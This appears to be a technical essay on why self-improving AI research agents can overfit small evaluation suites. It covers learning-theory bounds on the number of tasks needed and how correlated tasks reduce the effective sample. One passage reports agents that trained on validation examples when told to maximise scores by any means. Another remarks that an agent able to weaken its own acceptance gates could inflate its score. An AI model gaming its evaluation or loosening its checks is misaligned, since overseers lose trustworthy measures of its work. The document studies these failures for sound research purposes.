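In ordinary machine-learning research, adapting to a test set has caused much less overfitting than it could in the theoretical worst case. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes two 2019 studies that looked for such overfitting. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures. Models were noticeably less accurate on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over, which suggests that adaptive overfitting was not the main cause of the drop. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final leaderboards in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

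There are several explanations for this. Models that researchers submit tend to make similar predictions, so a thousand submissions amount to far fewer than a thousand independent draws. Researchers also don't behave like the adversary in the worst-case proofs. Bertran and colleagues add that good strategies can be described briefly, and a description made up of a familiar architecture, an optimizer and a few settings leaves little room to encode the quirks of thousands of test examples.

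They tested this idea on research agents built from Claude. An explorer agent improved a model over up to several hundred attempts, guided by its score on a validation set. On all eight datasets, its scores on hidden data stayed close to its validation scores. A second agent then received only the training data and a summary of the explorer's strategy, at most 32 tokens long. Counting a shortfall of up to 5% as a match, it matched the explorer at 38 of 41 points where the explorer had set a new best. In a separate experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model beat its previous best, a one-bit version of the Ladder. On hidden data, it did as well as, or slightly better than, an explorer that saw the full scores.

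The same agents overfitted when Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one. The agents often trained on the validation examples. The test was deliberately extreme, and for several tasks the researchers also shrank the validation sets or added label noise, but it shows that the agents' good record depends partly on what they can access.

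### Noisy selection on MLE-bench

Research agents lose performance when they choose among their own solutions. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) studied agents on the 22 Kaggle competitions of MLE-bench lite. An agent writes many programs for a competition and submits the one with the best validation score. The paper measures performance by medal rate, the share of attempts that would have won a Kaggle medal.

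Over 24 hours of search with AIDE, an earlier research agent, the medal rate implied by the validation scores kept climbing, while the rate on the test data levelled off and then slipped a little. Toledo and colleagues kept the search the same but chose the final program by its test score. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points, depending on the agent, compared with a baseline of about 47% for the best agents. When the test score also guided the search, the total improvement was 9.4 and 12.4 points for the two agents with more elaborate search methods, and 15 and 16.6 points for two greedy ones. For the elaborate methods, almost all of the loss from using validation scores therefore came from the choice of the final program.

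An agent could not recover all of these points in practice. The oracle chooses the program with the highest test score, which favors programs that were lucky on the test data, so its result is also inflated by the winner's curse. The oracle's result is an upper limit on what better selection could achieve with those programs.

Toledo and colleagues called their finding "systematic overfitting". *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by many of the same researchers, attributes the apparent overfitting to noisy evaluation rather than memorisation of the data. It points to bugs that inflated validation scores, failures in reading scores from a program's output, and random data splits that favoured some programs over others. The AIRA2 agent uses the same splits for every program, hides the evaluation labels, and uses separate data for the search and the final choice.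 Its average percentile rank on 30 competitions rose from 81.5% after 24 hours to 83.1% after 72, with no sign of the earlier decline. But it also differed from the earlier agents in its search, tools and computing power, so the longer improvement doesn't by itself prove the diagnosis.

The null loop shows that noise alone can produce the gap, because nothing in that loop memorises anything. Noise is also the more tractable problem, since consistent evaluation and repeats can reduce it. But this dispute is about solutions to a given competition. An outer loop could remove every error of this kind and still keep a harness that suits its particular competitions.

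### From thousands of examples to a few tasks

The reassuring results about ImageNet, Kaggle and the Claude agents all concern test sets with many examples. Seven of the eight validation sets that Bertran and colleagues used had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and the eighth had 5 million tokens of text. The standard error of an accuracy measured on 5,000 examples is at most 0.7 percentage points. Even picking the best of 100 independent and equally good models would inflate the score by less than 2 points. With 20 tasks and $\sigma_T=0.20$, the same choice among 100 rewrites would inflate the average score by about 11 points.

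The studies also tested what Srikanth and colleagues call first-order generalization, which is whether a method works on new data for the same task. A new ImageNet test set contains new pictures of the same kinds of object, and the final leaderboard of a Kaggle competition uses new data for the same problem. Neither shows whether a method that wins one competition would win another. That is second-order generalization, and meta-overfitting is a failure of it.

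Some of the reasons for the good record probably carry over. Successive versions of an agent are similar, like successive ImageNet models, so their scores are correlated, which reduces the inflation. An improver that looks for generally useful changes is also unlike a worst-case adversary.

The argument from short descriptions is much weaker for tasks. A few lines of code can't store the labels of 5,000 images, but they can recognise five datasets and load a recipe for each. A short harness can therefore still fit its whole selection suite. An improver that reads the agent's records on every task also has more of the access that led to overfitting in the extreme test. So the good record on large test sets is a reason to doubt the worst-case predictions, but it gives little assurance about a loop that has made a hundred decisions using ten tasks.

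### A promotion rule for reused tasks

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called REUSE, which accepts a rewrite only when the evidence for it holds up after accounting for this selection. The rule uses the same evaluation tasks in every round, and it has to guard against errors from picking the best of several candidates in a round, testing over many rounds, and proposing new candidates in light of old results.

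In each round the improver proposes $K$ candidates. REUSE runs them and the current agent on the same $n$ pass/fail tasks. For each candidate it counts the $M$ tasks on which the two agents have different outcomes, and the $n_+$ of these on which the candidate passes. If the candidate were no better than the current agent, it would win each such task with a probability of at most one half, like a coin toss. The probability of at least $n_+$ heads in $M$ tosses is

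$$\pi=P\!\left(\mathrm{Bin}(M,\tfrac12)\ge n_+\right),$$

and REUSE promotes a candidate only if $\pi$ is below a strict threshold. If several candidates pass, the one with the largest average gain wins.

The improver learns only which candidate was promoted, if any. It sees no scores and no results on individual tasks, although it may experiment as much as it likes on separate development data. This restriction makes adaptation countable. If $p$ of the first $t-1$ rounds ended in a promotion, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories of decisions. Given a particular history, the evaluation tasks have no further influence on the next candidates, so an ordinary test of each candidate is valid. REUSE then divides its total error allowance $\alpha$ among all the tests that any history could lead to. A candidate in round $t$, after $p$ promotions, receives

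$$\delta_{t,p}=\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{t(t+1)}\cdot\frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p}}.$$

The four fractions divide the allowance among the rounds, the possible numbers of earlier promotions, the candidates in a round and the possible histories.

These allowances add up to at most $\alpha$ over the entire run, so with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every promoted agent is better than the one it replaced, on average over the population that the evaluation tasks came from. The guarantee holds only if those tasks were drawn independently at random from that population and were not used in developing the starting agent.

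Sun and colleagues tested the rule on Covertype, a standard classification dataset. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a machine-learning program in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran each method 30 times with 2,000 reused examples for deciding promotions and 30 times with 10,000. They called a promotion false if it brought no gain on 50,000 separate examples. Three of the methods compare as follows with 2,000 reused examples.

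| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final true gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate in each round, if its score rises | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Ordinary test with its error level split evenly over all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

The share of false promotions was as high as 20.7% with an evolutionary search, one of the other methods, and zero with REUSE. Some of these promotions may have been tiny real gains, since even 50,000 examples leave some noise. The false promotions also did little harm. The simple best-candidate rule reached the same final gain as REUSE, and its score on the reused examples overstated that gain by only 0.43 points. With thousands of examples, a loop can make many small mistakes and still reach a similar final gain.

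The evenly split test made no false promotions either, so the experiment doesn't show that the allowance for adaptation prevented any. REUSE's practical advantage over that test probably came from using more of its error allowance in the early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find. Because REUSE allows for adaptation, it has a proof that the evenly split test lacks.

All of these promotions were on one dataset, so they are improvements on new rows of Covertype. To certify that an agent is better at research in general, REUSE would need a sample of research tasks instead of rows, and small suites have too few tasks to meet its standard of evidence. Suppose that $\alpha=0.05$, that each round has one candidate, and that REUSE uses half of each allowance for the promotion test and the rest for a confidence bound on the size of the gain. A candidate in the first round then has to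 win at least eight tasks and lose none, so REUSE could never promote anything on a suite of seven pass/fail tasks, the number in RE-Bench. By round 20, after one earlier promotion, a candidate needs 21 wins and no losses, so even a suite of 20 tasks is too small.

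## How many tasks learning theory asks for

A suite of 20 tasks is too small for REUSE and would be too small for most other rules with a mathematical guarantee. Learning theory studies when a result on a sample also holds for the population it was drawn from. It gives formulas for sample complexity, the number of independent examples (here, tasks) needed to support a conclusion at a stated error and confidence. For self-improving agents, these formulas give numbers from hundreds of tasks to millions. These are worst-case figures, and real loops may need far fewer tasks, but the formulas show which factors increase the number.

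### A fixed list of candidates

Suppose that $N$ versions of an agent exist before anyone runs the selection tasks. Each version scores between 0 and 1 on each task, and the $T$ tasks are independent draws from the population of interest. For a single version, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average score $\hat g$ is too high by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$P(\hat g-g\ge\varepsilon)\le e^{-2T\varepsilon^2},$$

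where $g$ is its true average. The chance that this happens to at least one of $N$ versions is at most $N$ times as large. Setting $Ne^{-2T\varepsilon^2}$ equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $T$ gives

$$T\ge\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With that many tasks, all the overestimates stay below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The guarantee therefore covers whichever version scores highest.

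For 100 candidates, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 380 tasks. With 20 tasks, it guarantees only that no score is more than 0.44 too high.

The required accuracy matters much more than the number of candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the requirement from 380 tasks to 610, but halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples it. The better memory in the earlier example gained only 0.03, and $\varepsilon=0.03$ requires about 4,200 tasks. The formula doesn't include the number of runs per task, because in the worst case a version always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others, so a second run adds no information.

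### Every harness the improver could write

An improver writes new versions of the harness after seeing how earlier ones scored, so there is no list of candidates in advance. One solution is to count every harness it could have written. The bound then holds however the improver searched, because the final harness is among those counted.

A list of all 1,000-bit descriptions, each equivalent to about 125 characters of plain text, has $N=2^{1000}$ entries. The bound uses only the logarithm, $\ln N=693$, but still comes to about 35,000 tasks. A 50-kilobyte harness has 400,000 bits.

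| What the bound covers | $\ln N$ | Tasks for $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Tasks for $\varepsilon=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version, fixed in advance | 0 | 150 | 600 |
| 100 versions, fixed in advance | 4.6 | 380 | 1,520 |
| Every 1,000-bit harness | 693 | 35,000 | 139,000 |
| Every 50-kilobyte harness | 277,000 | 14 million | 55 million |

The top row applies to an evaluator with fresh tasks. The finished agent is a single candidate that the fresh tasks did not influence, so the number of rewrites the loop tried and the length of the harness don't matter. Anyone who relies on the selection score instead has to account for the entire search.

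### Baxter's environment of tasks

The formula above treats a task as a single score. But a research task also contains data, and an evaluator could collect more data for each task instead of adding tasks. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, first published in 2000, Baxter (2011) works out how many tasks a learner needs and how much data it needs for each.

Baxter's learner faces an environment of related tasks. Each task is a probability distribution $P$ over examples, and another distribution, $Q$, determines which tasks come up. Recognising the letter A might be one task and recognising B another. The learner chooses a hypothesis space $\mathcal H$, the set of solutions it will consider on every task. For example, it might consider only solutions that first straighten a tilted letter, which helps with the whole alphabet. A harness has a similar role in a research agent because it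 influences which programs the agent tries.

The quality of a hypothesis space is the error of its best solution, averaged over tasks:

$$\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_{P\sim Q}\Big[\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathrm{er}_P(h)\Big].$$

Here $\mathrm{er}_P(h)$ is the expected error of solution $h$ on task $P$. The learner estimates this quantity from $T$ tasks with $m$ examples each. Baxter proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no hypothesis space is worse than it looks by more than $\varepsilon$, provided that

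$$T\ge\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8C_1}{\delta}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
m\ge\max\left\{\frac{256}{T\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8C_2}{\delta},\ \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

$C_1$ measures how many substantially different hypothesis spaces the learner can choose from. $C_2$ measures how many substantially different combinations of solutions the learner could use on the $T$ tasks.

The condition on $T$ doesn't contain $m$, so no number of examples per task makes up for having too few tasks. With unlimited examples, the learner would know exactly how well each hypothesis space suits these $T$ tasks, but it would know no more about the rest of the environment. For example, a learner given a million pictures of the letter A still can't tell whether a way of reading letters will work on the letter O.

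More tasks can, however, reduce the number of examples needed for each. In Baxter's main application, a neural network with $W$ weights computes $k$ features that all the tasks share, and each task adds a small output layer. With $T$ tasks, the number of examples needed per task grows like $k+W/T$. Ignoring constants, if there are 10,000 weights and 20 features, a single task would need about 10,000 examples, while each of 1,000 tasks would need about 30. But guaranteeing that the features work on new tasks requires the number of tasks to grow in proportion to $W$.

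If the learner only has to do well on the $T$ tasks it already has, the condition on $T$ disappears and the condition on $m$ stays almost the same. This is the same distinction between fixed and random tasks as before.

Baxter's guarantee bounds average error across tasks, so a good hypothesis space can still fail badly on some new tasks. By Markov's inequality, if the measured error plus $\varepsilon$ is 0.10, at most 20% of new tasks can have a best available error of 0.5 or more.

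The theorem's constants are too large for planning. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem requires 130,000 tasks even when there is only one hypothesis space to choose from. Experiments have succeeded with far fewer tasks. In one that Baxter describes, from work with Peter Bartlett, a system learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn 2,600 new ones.

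### Choosing an algorithm from sample problems

Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, study a choice even closer to what an outer loop does. Someone has a family of algorithms for one kind of problem, tries them on a random sample of such problems and keeps the one with the best average performance. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning the chosen algorithm is very likely to be close to the best in the family.

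If scores lie between 0 and $H$, then

$$T\ge c\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\left(d+\ln\frac1\delta\right)$$

sample problems are enough to bring every algorithm's average within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, where $c$ is a constant. The winner is then within $2\varepsilon$ of the best algorithm in the family, since its own score may be $\varepsilon$ too high and the best one's $\varepsilon$ too low.

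The number $d$ is the family's pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexibly the family can fit a set of problems. The family shatters a set of problems if each problem can be given a threshold score so that, for every subset, some algorithm in the family beats the thresholds on exactly the problems in that subset. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set the family can shatter.

This definition separates general changes to a harness from collections of tricks. A family with a single on/off switch for a shorter memory contains two harnesses, so its pseudo-dimension is at most 1. If harnesses can instead carry any selection of stored recipes for 50 known datasets, the family can produce every pattern of high and low scores on those 50 tasks, so its pseudo-dimension is at least 50. The number of tasks needed grows with the number of separate tricks the improver could combine.

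For a finite family of $N$ algorithms, the pseudo-dimension $d$ is at most $\log_2 N$. Gupta and Roughgarden mention a portfolio of seven programs for solving logic problems, which would have a pseudo-dimension of at most 2. They also prove that many infinite families of simple algorithms have small pseudo-dimensions. One motivation for their work was the 2016 auction in which the US government bought back broadcasting licences. Its designers had used trial and error on artificial examples to choose a rule for ordering the stations. The theory gives some justification for this method when the family of rules is simple enough.

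Continuous settings seem harder because there are infinitely many of them, and a tiny change in one can abruptly change what an algorithm does. In *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?*, Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues (2019) found that many of these cases are manageable because, for a fixed problem, a limited number of boundaries divides many algorithms' settings into regions. Within each region, performance is constant or follows a simple formula.

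Suppose an algorithm has one continuous setting, and its score on any given problem is constant except for at most ten jumps. On $d$ problems there are at most $10d$ jumps, which divide the range of the setting into at most $10d+1$ intervals. To shatter the $d$ problems, the settings must produce $2^d$ different patterns, so $2^d$ can't exceed $10d+1$. The largest possible $d$ is 5, so choosing from an infinite range of settings can take about as few problems as choosing from a short list.

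Their guarantee holds whether a person or a program tunes the settings, and whatever method they use. It is also close to the best possible in the worst case. It suits an outer loop that adjusts a few numbers in a fixed harness, such as the length of the memory or the number of first drafts. A loop that writes new code is much harder to cover, because a new rule can add a boundary for any task. *Data-driven Algorithm Design* (2020), a survey of this field, notes that a complex enough family can "memorize specific solutions to training instances".

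### Agents that change their own range of options

A self-improving agent may also enlarge the family it chooses from. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when this makes a learnable problem unlearnable.

One example is a program that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. The program may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its score on the available data. Each increase keeps all the old polynomials and adds new ones, so the best fit never gets worse. If nothing limits the degree, the program can eventually fit any labelling of any finite set of points, including a random one.

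The theorem concerns the policy-reachable envelope, which is the union of all the families the agent could reach by its own rule for accepting changes. The envelope's size is its VC dimension, the version of pseudo-dimension for yes/no predictions. A learning guarantee that holds for every data distribution is possible if and only if this dimension is finite. Limiting the VC dimension of each family separately isn't enough, because a family with only one predictor has a VC dimension of zero, but the union of many such families can fit anything.

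Wang and colleagues also propose a rule with two gates. It accepts a change only if both of these conditions hold:

- The error on separate validation data falls by at least $2\varepsilon_V+\tau$. Here $\varepsilon_V$ is the largest likely error in any validation estimate, and $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having.
- The new family stays inside an envelope of limited capacity that someone fixed before seeing the validation data.

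The factor of 2 is there because the old version may look worse than it is and the new one may look better. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least $\tau$, even if the agent reuses the same validation data many times. But the agent must not be able to weaken the gates, since doing so could also raise its score.

These results assume independent examples from one unchanging distribution, a bounded loss and validation data independent of the training data. Most of them cover one kind of self-modification at a time. If an agent changes several parts at once, the limit has to apply to everything it could reach by combining the changes. The proof that self-modification can destroy learnability also assumes that the agent always has a change available that increases capacity without worsening the fit, and that its utility directly rewards capacity. Few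 real outer loops give such a reward, although an agent's capacity could also grow too large for its data without one.

The theorem's examples are data points, so applying it to meta-overfitting means replacing them with research tasks. The distinction between finite and infinite capacity is then of little practical help, because any limit on a harness's length makes the number of possible harnesses finite. A 50-kilobyte limit satisfies the theorem, but the number of tasks needed is still the 14 million in the table. The validation gate has a similar problem. With 20 tasks and only 100 possible versions, $\varepsilon_V$ is about 0.46 by the two-sided form of the simple bound, so a rewrite would have to raise the average score by more than 0.9 to pass.

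### How short a successful strategy can be

The count of all possible harnesses assumes that the improver might use every bit to fit the selection tasks. If a successful strategy can be described much more briefly, the count is smaller. In the experiments discussed above, Bertran and colleagues tested how short such descriptions can be. Their eight tasks were to predict incomes from census data, classify synthetic gene-expression data, judge the sentiment of film reviews, classify images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, train an image-generating model, train a language model, and predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

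In the first design, output compression, a reproducer had to rebuild the explorer's model from a summary. A third agent, the compressor, wrote the summary from the explorer's records in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reproducer couldn't see the explorer's code or the validation set, so it could get information about the validation data only from the summary.

Reproducers matched the explorer equally often with either limit, and all their failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On the language-modelling task, the explorer's design had about 30 non-default choices. Reproducers matched its performance with prompts as short as 16 tokens but did much worse with 8, which was too short to include the batch size and some details of the network.

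The prompts did carry what the explorer had learned. When Bertran and colleagues left the strategy blank on six of the datasets, the reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first attempt and much worse than its later ones. The test was needed because the reproducers already knew a lot about machine learning and might have done as well without any prompt.

In the second design, input compression, the explorer received only the one-bit feedback described earlier. With a limit of 50 attempts and 7 improvements, about 14 million possible sequences of answers end in the seventh improvement, so $\ln N$ is only about 16. With 5,000 validation examples, the error is guaranteed to be at most 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. A sharper formula for classification gives bounds between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification datasets. The actual differences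 between validation and hidden scores were at most 1.9 points and lay within the guaranteed range.

Compression also exposed overfitting. In the runs where explorers could train on the validation examples, reproducers with 128-token prompts fell clearly short at all 38 overfitted checkpoints. They also fell short at 6 of the other 64, so a failure to reproduce a result doesn't prove that the original had overfitted.

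An outer loop could also use one-bit feedback, where the improver learns only whether each proposal was accepted on the selection tasks. A run of 99 proposals with at most seven acceptances has about 16 billion possible histories, so $\ln N$ is about 23.5. About 1,300 tasks would then be enough for $\varepsilon=0.1$, compared with 14 million for an unrestricted 50-kilobyte harness. The improver in AIDE² reads detailed records of each run, so the smaller number doesn't apply to it.

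Every research suite in the earlier table has far fewer than even 1,300 tasks, and a short strategy can't make up for the shortage. If a rewrite can be specified in 10 bits, the simple bound limits the overestimate to about 2 percentage points with 10,000 examples, but only to 70 percentage points with 10 tasks.

### Worst cases and typical cases

All these bounds give a sufficient number of tasks, but fewer may be enough. Hoeffding's inequality allows for scores that are always 0 or 1, and multiplying by $N$ allows for candidates whose errors never overlap. Successive rewrites of one agent usually have similar errors, and most gains vary much less than the worst case allows.

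The table below shows how much difference the variance makes when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. Its last row assumes normally distributed errors, unlimited repeats and the earlier value of $\sigma_T=0.20$.

| Assumption | Tasks for one fixed agent | Tasks for the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores anywhere from 0 to 1 | 150 | 380 |
| Gains anywhere from −1 to 1 | 600 | 1,520 |
| Gains with a standard deviation of 0.20 between tasks | 11 | 44 |

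The second row is higher than the first because a gain is the difference between two scores, so it has twice the range. The last row is more realistic if 0.20 is about right, but someone has to estimate that value from data, and an estimate from five or ten tasks is unreliable. The assumption of normal errors is also weakest for a trick that produces a huge gain on a few tasks and none on the others.

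The bounds are too optimistic in another respect. They assume that tasks are drawn independently from a defined population, but the tasks in real suites are not. If 380 tasks consist of 38 groups of ten near-copies, they carry about as much information as 38 tasks.

### Knowledge that the description leaves out

A few words can specify a complicated strategy because the language model reading them has already learned so much. In the language-modelling prompts, for example, the word "Muon" specified an entire optimization algorithm. The length of a rewrite therefore measures only the information it adds to what the model has already learned.

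This doesn't invalidate the description-length bound, provided the model's knowledge is independent of the selection tasks. It also suggests a way to improve the bound. The simple version treats every string of a given length as equally likely, including nonsense. For a 32-token prompt and 5,000 examples, this gives a possible error of about 20 percentage points, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A better version would assign each rewrite a probability $p$ before anyone sees the selection tasks, and replace $\ln N$ with $\ln(1/p)$. If a language model would have proposed a rewrite one time in a thousand without seeing the tasks, about 500 tasks would be enough for $\varepsilon=0.1$. Bertran and colleagues suggest using a language model's probabilities this way for strategy prompts, but say how to do it is an open question.

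The bound fails if the model was trained on solutions to the selection tasks. This may be true of many research tasks, because they come from public competitions and papers. The instruction "recall the winning solution and start from it" is only a few words long, but it could raise the score on every well-known competition in a suite without helping on an unpublished problem. The number of bits in the rewrite doesn't reflect this, because the solutions are stored in the model rather than the harness.

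Bertran and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their own experiments. Two findings count against memorisation. Their explorers improved gradually instead of starting with their best result, and the reproducers did worse with very short prompts. They conclude that datasets collected after the model's training would be a more direct test. For a self-improving agent, the equivalent is a set of tasks whose solutions were published only after the language model's training cutoff.

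## When tasks count as different from one another

Suppose a suite has twenty Kaggle competitions that all use tables of customer data. A rewrite that improves how the agent handles missing values will probably help on most of them, so an evaluator who has seen the gain on the first few learns little from the rest. The bounds from learning theory should therefore be calculated with the effective number of tasks, which is the number of independent tasks that would provide as much information as the suite.

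### The effective number of tasks

Take a suite of $F$ families with $k$ tasks each. The task effect from the variance formula now has two parts:

$$b_{fj}=u_f+v_{fj}.$$

All tasks in family $f$ share $u_f$, while $v_{fj}$ belongs to task $j$ alone. If their variances are $\sigma_F^2$ and $\sigma_V^2$, the between-task variance is $\sigma_T^2=\sigma_F^2+\sigma_V^2$, and the gains on two tasks from the same family have the correlation

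$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sigma_T^2}.$$

The average gain over the suite contains $F$ independent family effects and $Fk$ independent task effects, so its variance, leaving out run noise, is

$$\frac{\sigma_F^2}{F}+\frac{\sigma_V^2}{Fk}=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{Fk}\bigl[1+(k-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With $n$ independent tasks the variance would be $\sigma_T^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of tasks:

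$$T_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Fk}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $F/\rho$. The table shows four ways to arrange sixty tasks when $\rho=0.4$. The standard errors assume unlimited repeats and the earlier value of $\sigma_T=0.20$.

| Families | Tasks per family | Effective number | Ceiling with unlimited tasks per family | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 0.076 |
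| 6 | 10 | 13.0 | 15 | 0.055 |
| 20 | 3 | 33.3 | 50 | 0.035 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 150 | 0.026 |

With three families, the suite's effective number of independent tasks is already close to its ceiling. Adding a single task from a new family would increase that number more than adding a thousand tasks from the same three families, which would raise it by less than one.

Survey statisticians call the factor $1+(k-1)\rho$ the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) credits to Leslie Kish. Even a small correlation matters when families are large. *The instructional modality used for contextual vertical integration of anatomy*, a teaching trial, planned for about 396 students in 33 tutorial groups. It assumed a correlation of only 0.05 within groups, which reduced the effective sample to about 255 students.

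Medical researchers face the same constraint when they assign whole clinics to a treatment. According to *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, the number of clinics willing to take part often limits such trials, and recruiting more patients per clinic adds only limited precision. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* gives an example with five clusters in each arm. If the correlation within clusters is above 0.079, the trial can't have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, however many patients each cluster contains.

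### Which correlation matters

The $\rho$ in the formula is the correlation between different tasks' gains from a change to the agent. Tasks on the same topic can benefit from different changes. For example, one image-classification task might take a minute per experiment and another six hours. A change that makes the agent run many quick experiments would help on the first but not the second, and it might also help on a task about house prices if its experiments are quick.

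Two language-model tests show that surface resemblance is an unreliable guide to how independent questions are. DROP and RACE-H both ask several questions about each passage of text. Miller calculated their standard errors with and without allowing for this grouping. On DROP, allowing for it tripled the standard error, so the test's 9,622 questions were worth only about 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, it raised the standard error by 10%.

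Those figures are for scores, and correlated scores don't imply correlated gains. Every version of an agent may score poorly on two hard tasks, even if different changes to the agent would improve its score on each. When comparing two agents, Miller therefore applies the grouping to the differences in their scores. The same calculation works for comparing an agent before and after a rewrite.

The correlation also depends on the rewrite, so a suite varied enough to test one rewrite can be too narrow to test another. The dataset rule from the earlier example helps on one task and does nothing for others in the same family, so grouping tasks by family explains almost none of the variation in its gains. A better way to clean tables might raise every score in one family and none elsewhere, which puts $\rho$ close to 1.

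### Estimating the correlation from gains

The most direct way to estimate $\rho$ is to run both versions of the agent on several tasks from each family and compare the variation in gains between families with the variation within them. Each task needs repeated runs, because run noise makes tasks look more independent than they are. With $\rho=0.4$, $\sigma_T=0.20$, $\sigma_R=0.30$ and one run per task, the correlation between measured gains within a family is only 0.12. An evaluator who mistook that for $\rho$ would count the sixty tasks in three families as equivalent to 18 independent tasks instead of 7.

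An evaluator can also fit a statistical model with one random effect per family, as in the equation for $b_{fj}$ above. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares this kind of model with Miller's formula. The model assumes a single variance for all families, so it is only approximate if some families are much more uniform than others. Miller's formula uses the observed scores and doesn't need that assumption.

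Both methods are unreliable with few families. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the standard minimum for this kind of error estimate. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the usual confidence intervals fail on small grouped tests and recommends a Bayesian model of the groups instead. Such a model can represent the uncertainty accurately, but a suite with three families still provides only three family effects to estimate from.

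A simpler check is to leave out one family at a time. Suppose the average gains in three equally large families are 0.12, 0 and 0. The overall gain is 0.04, but it disappears if the evaluator drops the first family. The standard error calculated from the three family averages is also 0.04, so the evidence for a general gain is weak even if each family has a hundred tasks. In a more demanding version, the evaluator reruns the outer loop without one family and tests the resulting agent on that family, which requires a full run of the loop for each family.

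METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, has a suite of 228 tasks in 79 families. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, calculates its error bars by resampling whole families, which keeps related tasks together. If the correlation $\rho$ between tasks in the same family were 0.4 and the families were equally large, the 228 tasks would provide about as much information as 130 independent tasks.

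When families differ in size, the choice of weighting also determines what the average represents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that weighting every task equally estimates performance on a randomly chosen task, while weighting every family equally estimates performance on a task from a randomly chosen family. METR compromises by weighting each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A suite with fifty Kaggle competitions and five tasks of other kinds could show a large gain when tasks are weighted equally and a small one when families are.

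### Comparing how tasks rank agents

Many studies measure task diversity by checking whether a set of agents ranks in the same order on different tasks. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tasks give identical rankings, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. An easy task and a hard one can produce the same ranking, so the statistic doesn't depend on difficulty.

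*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) applies this method to 54 benchmarks for agents. The method starts with the benchmark least correlated with the rest, then repeatedly adds the benchmark whose highest correlation with any already chosen is lowest. After 12 benchmarks, each remaining one had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, was the thirteenth chosen.

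This procedure may favour noisy benchmarks, because noise also lowers correlations. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), a study of tests for AI systems that act in the physical world, notes the same problem with its own measure. A benchmark whose scores cannot be predicted from any other benchmark may measure something distinctive or may just be unreliable.

*BenchScope* (2026) instead counts the independent directions in which scores vary. Its measure, effective dimensionality, is 1 when all tasks rank models the same way and rises as the tasks separate models along more directions. The six benchmarks of a well-known leaderboard for language models had an effective dimensionality of only 1.7. *BenchScope* also found that the categories designers assign to their tasks are an unreliable guide to what the tasks measure.

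Whether two tasks count as different depends on which models are compared. In *BenchScope*'s data, scores on MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a reasoning test, had a correlation of about 0.5 across 4,576 models but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. The positive correlation arose because larger models tended to do better on both tests. Successive versions of one research agent all use the same language model, so an evaluator may learn little about them from correlations measured across different models.

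### The correlations in DiscoGen

Goldie and colleagues used rank correlations to check whether DiscoGen's tasks are varied. They compared three language models in the same harness, and a standard baseline algorithm, on a fixed set of DiscoGen tasks. The average Spearman correlation between tasks was about 0.4, which they consider high enough to show a real signal but low enough that the tasks are not redundant.

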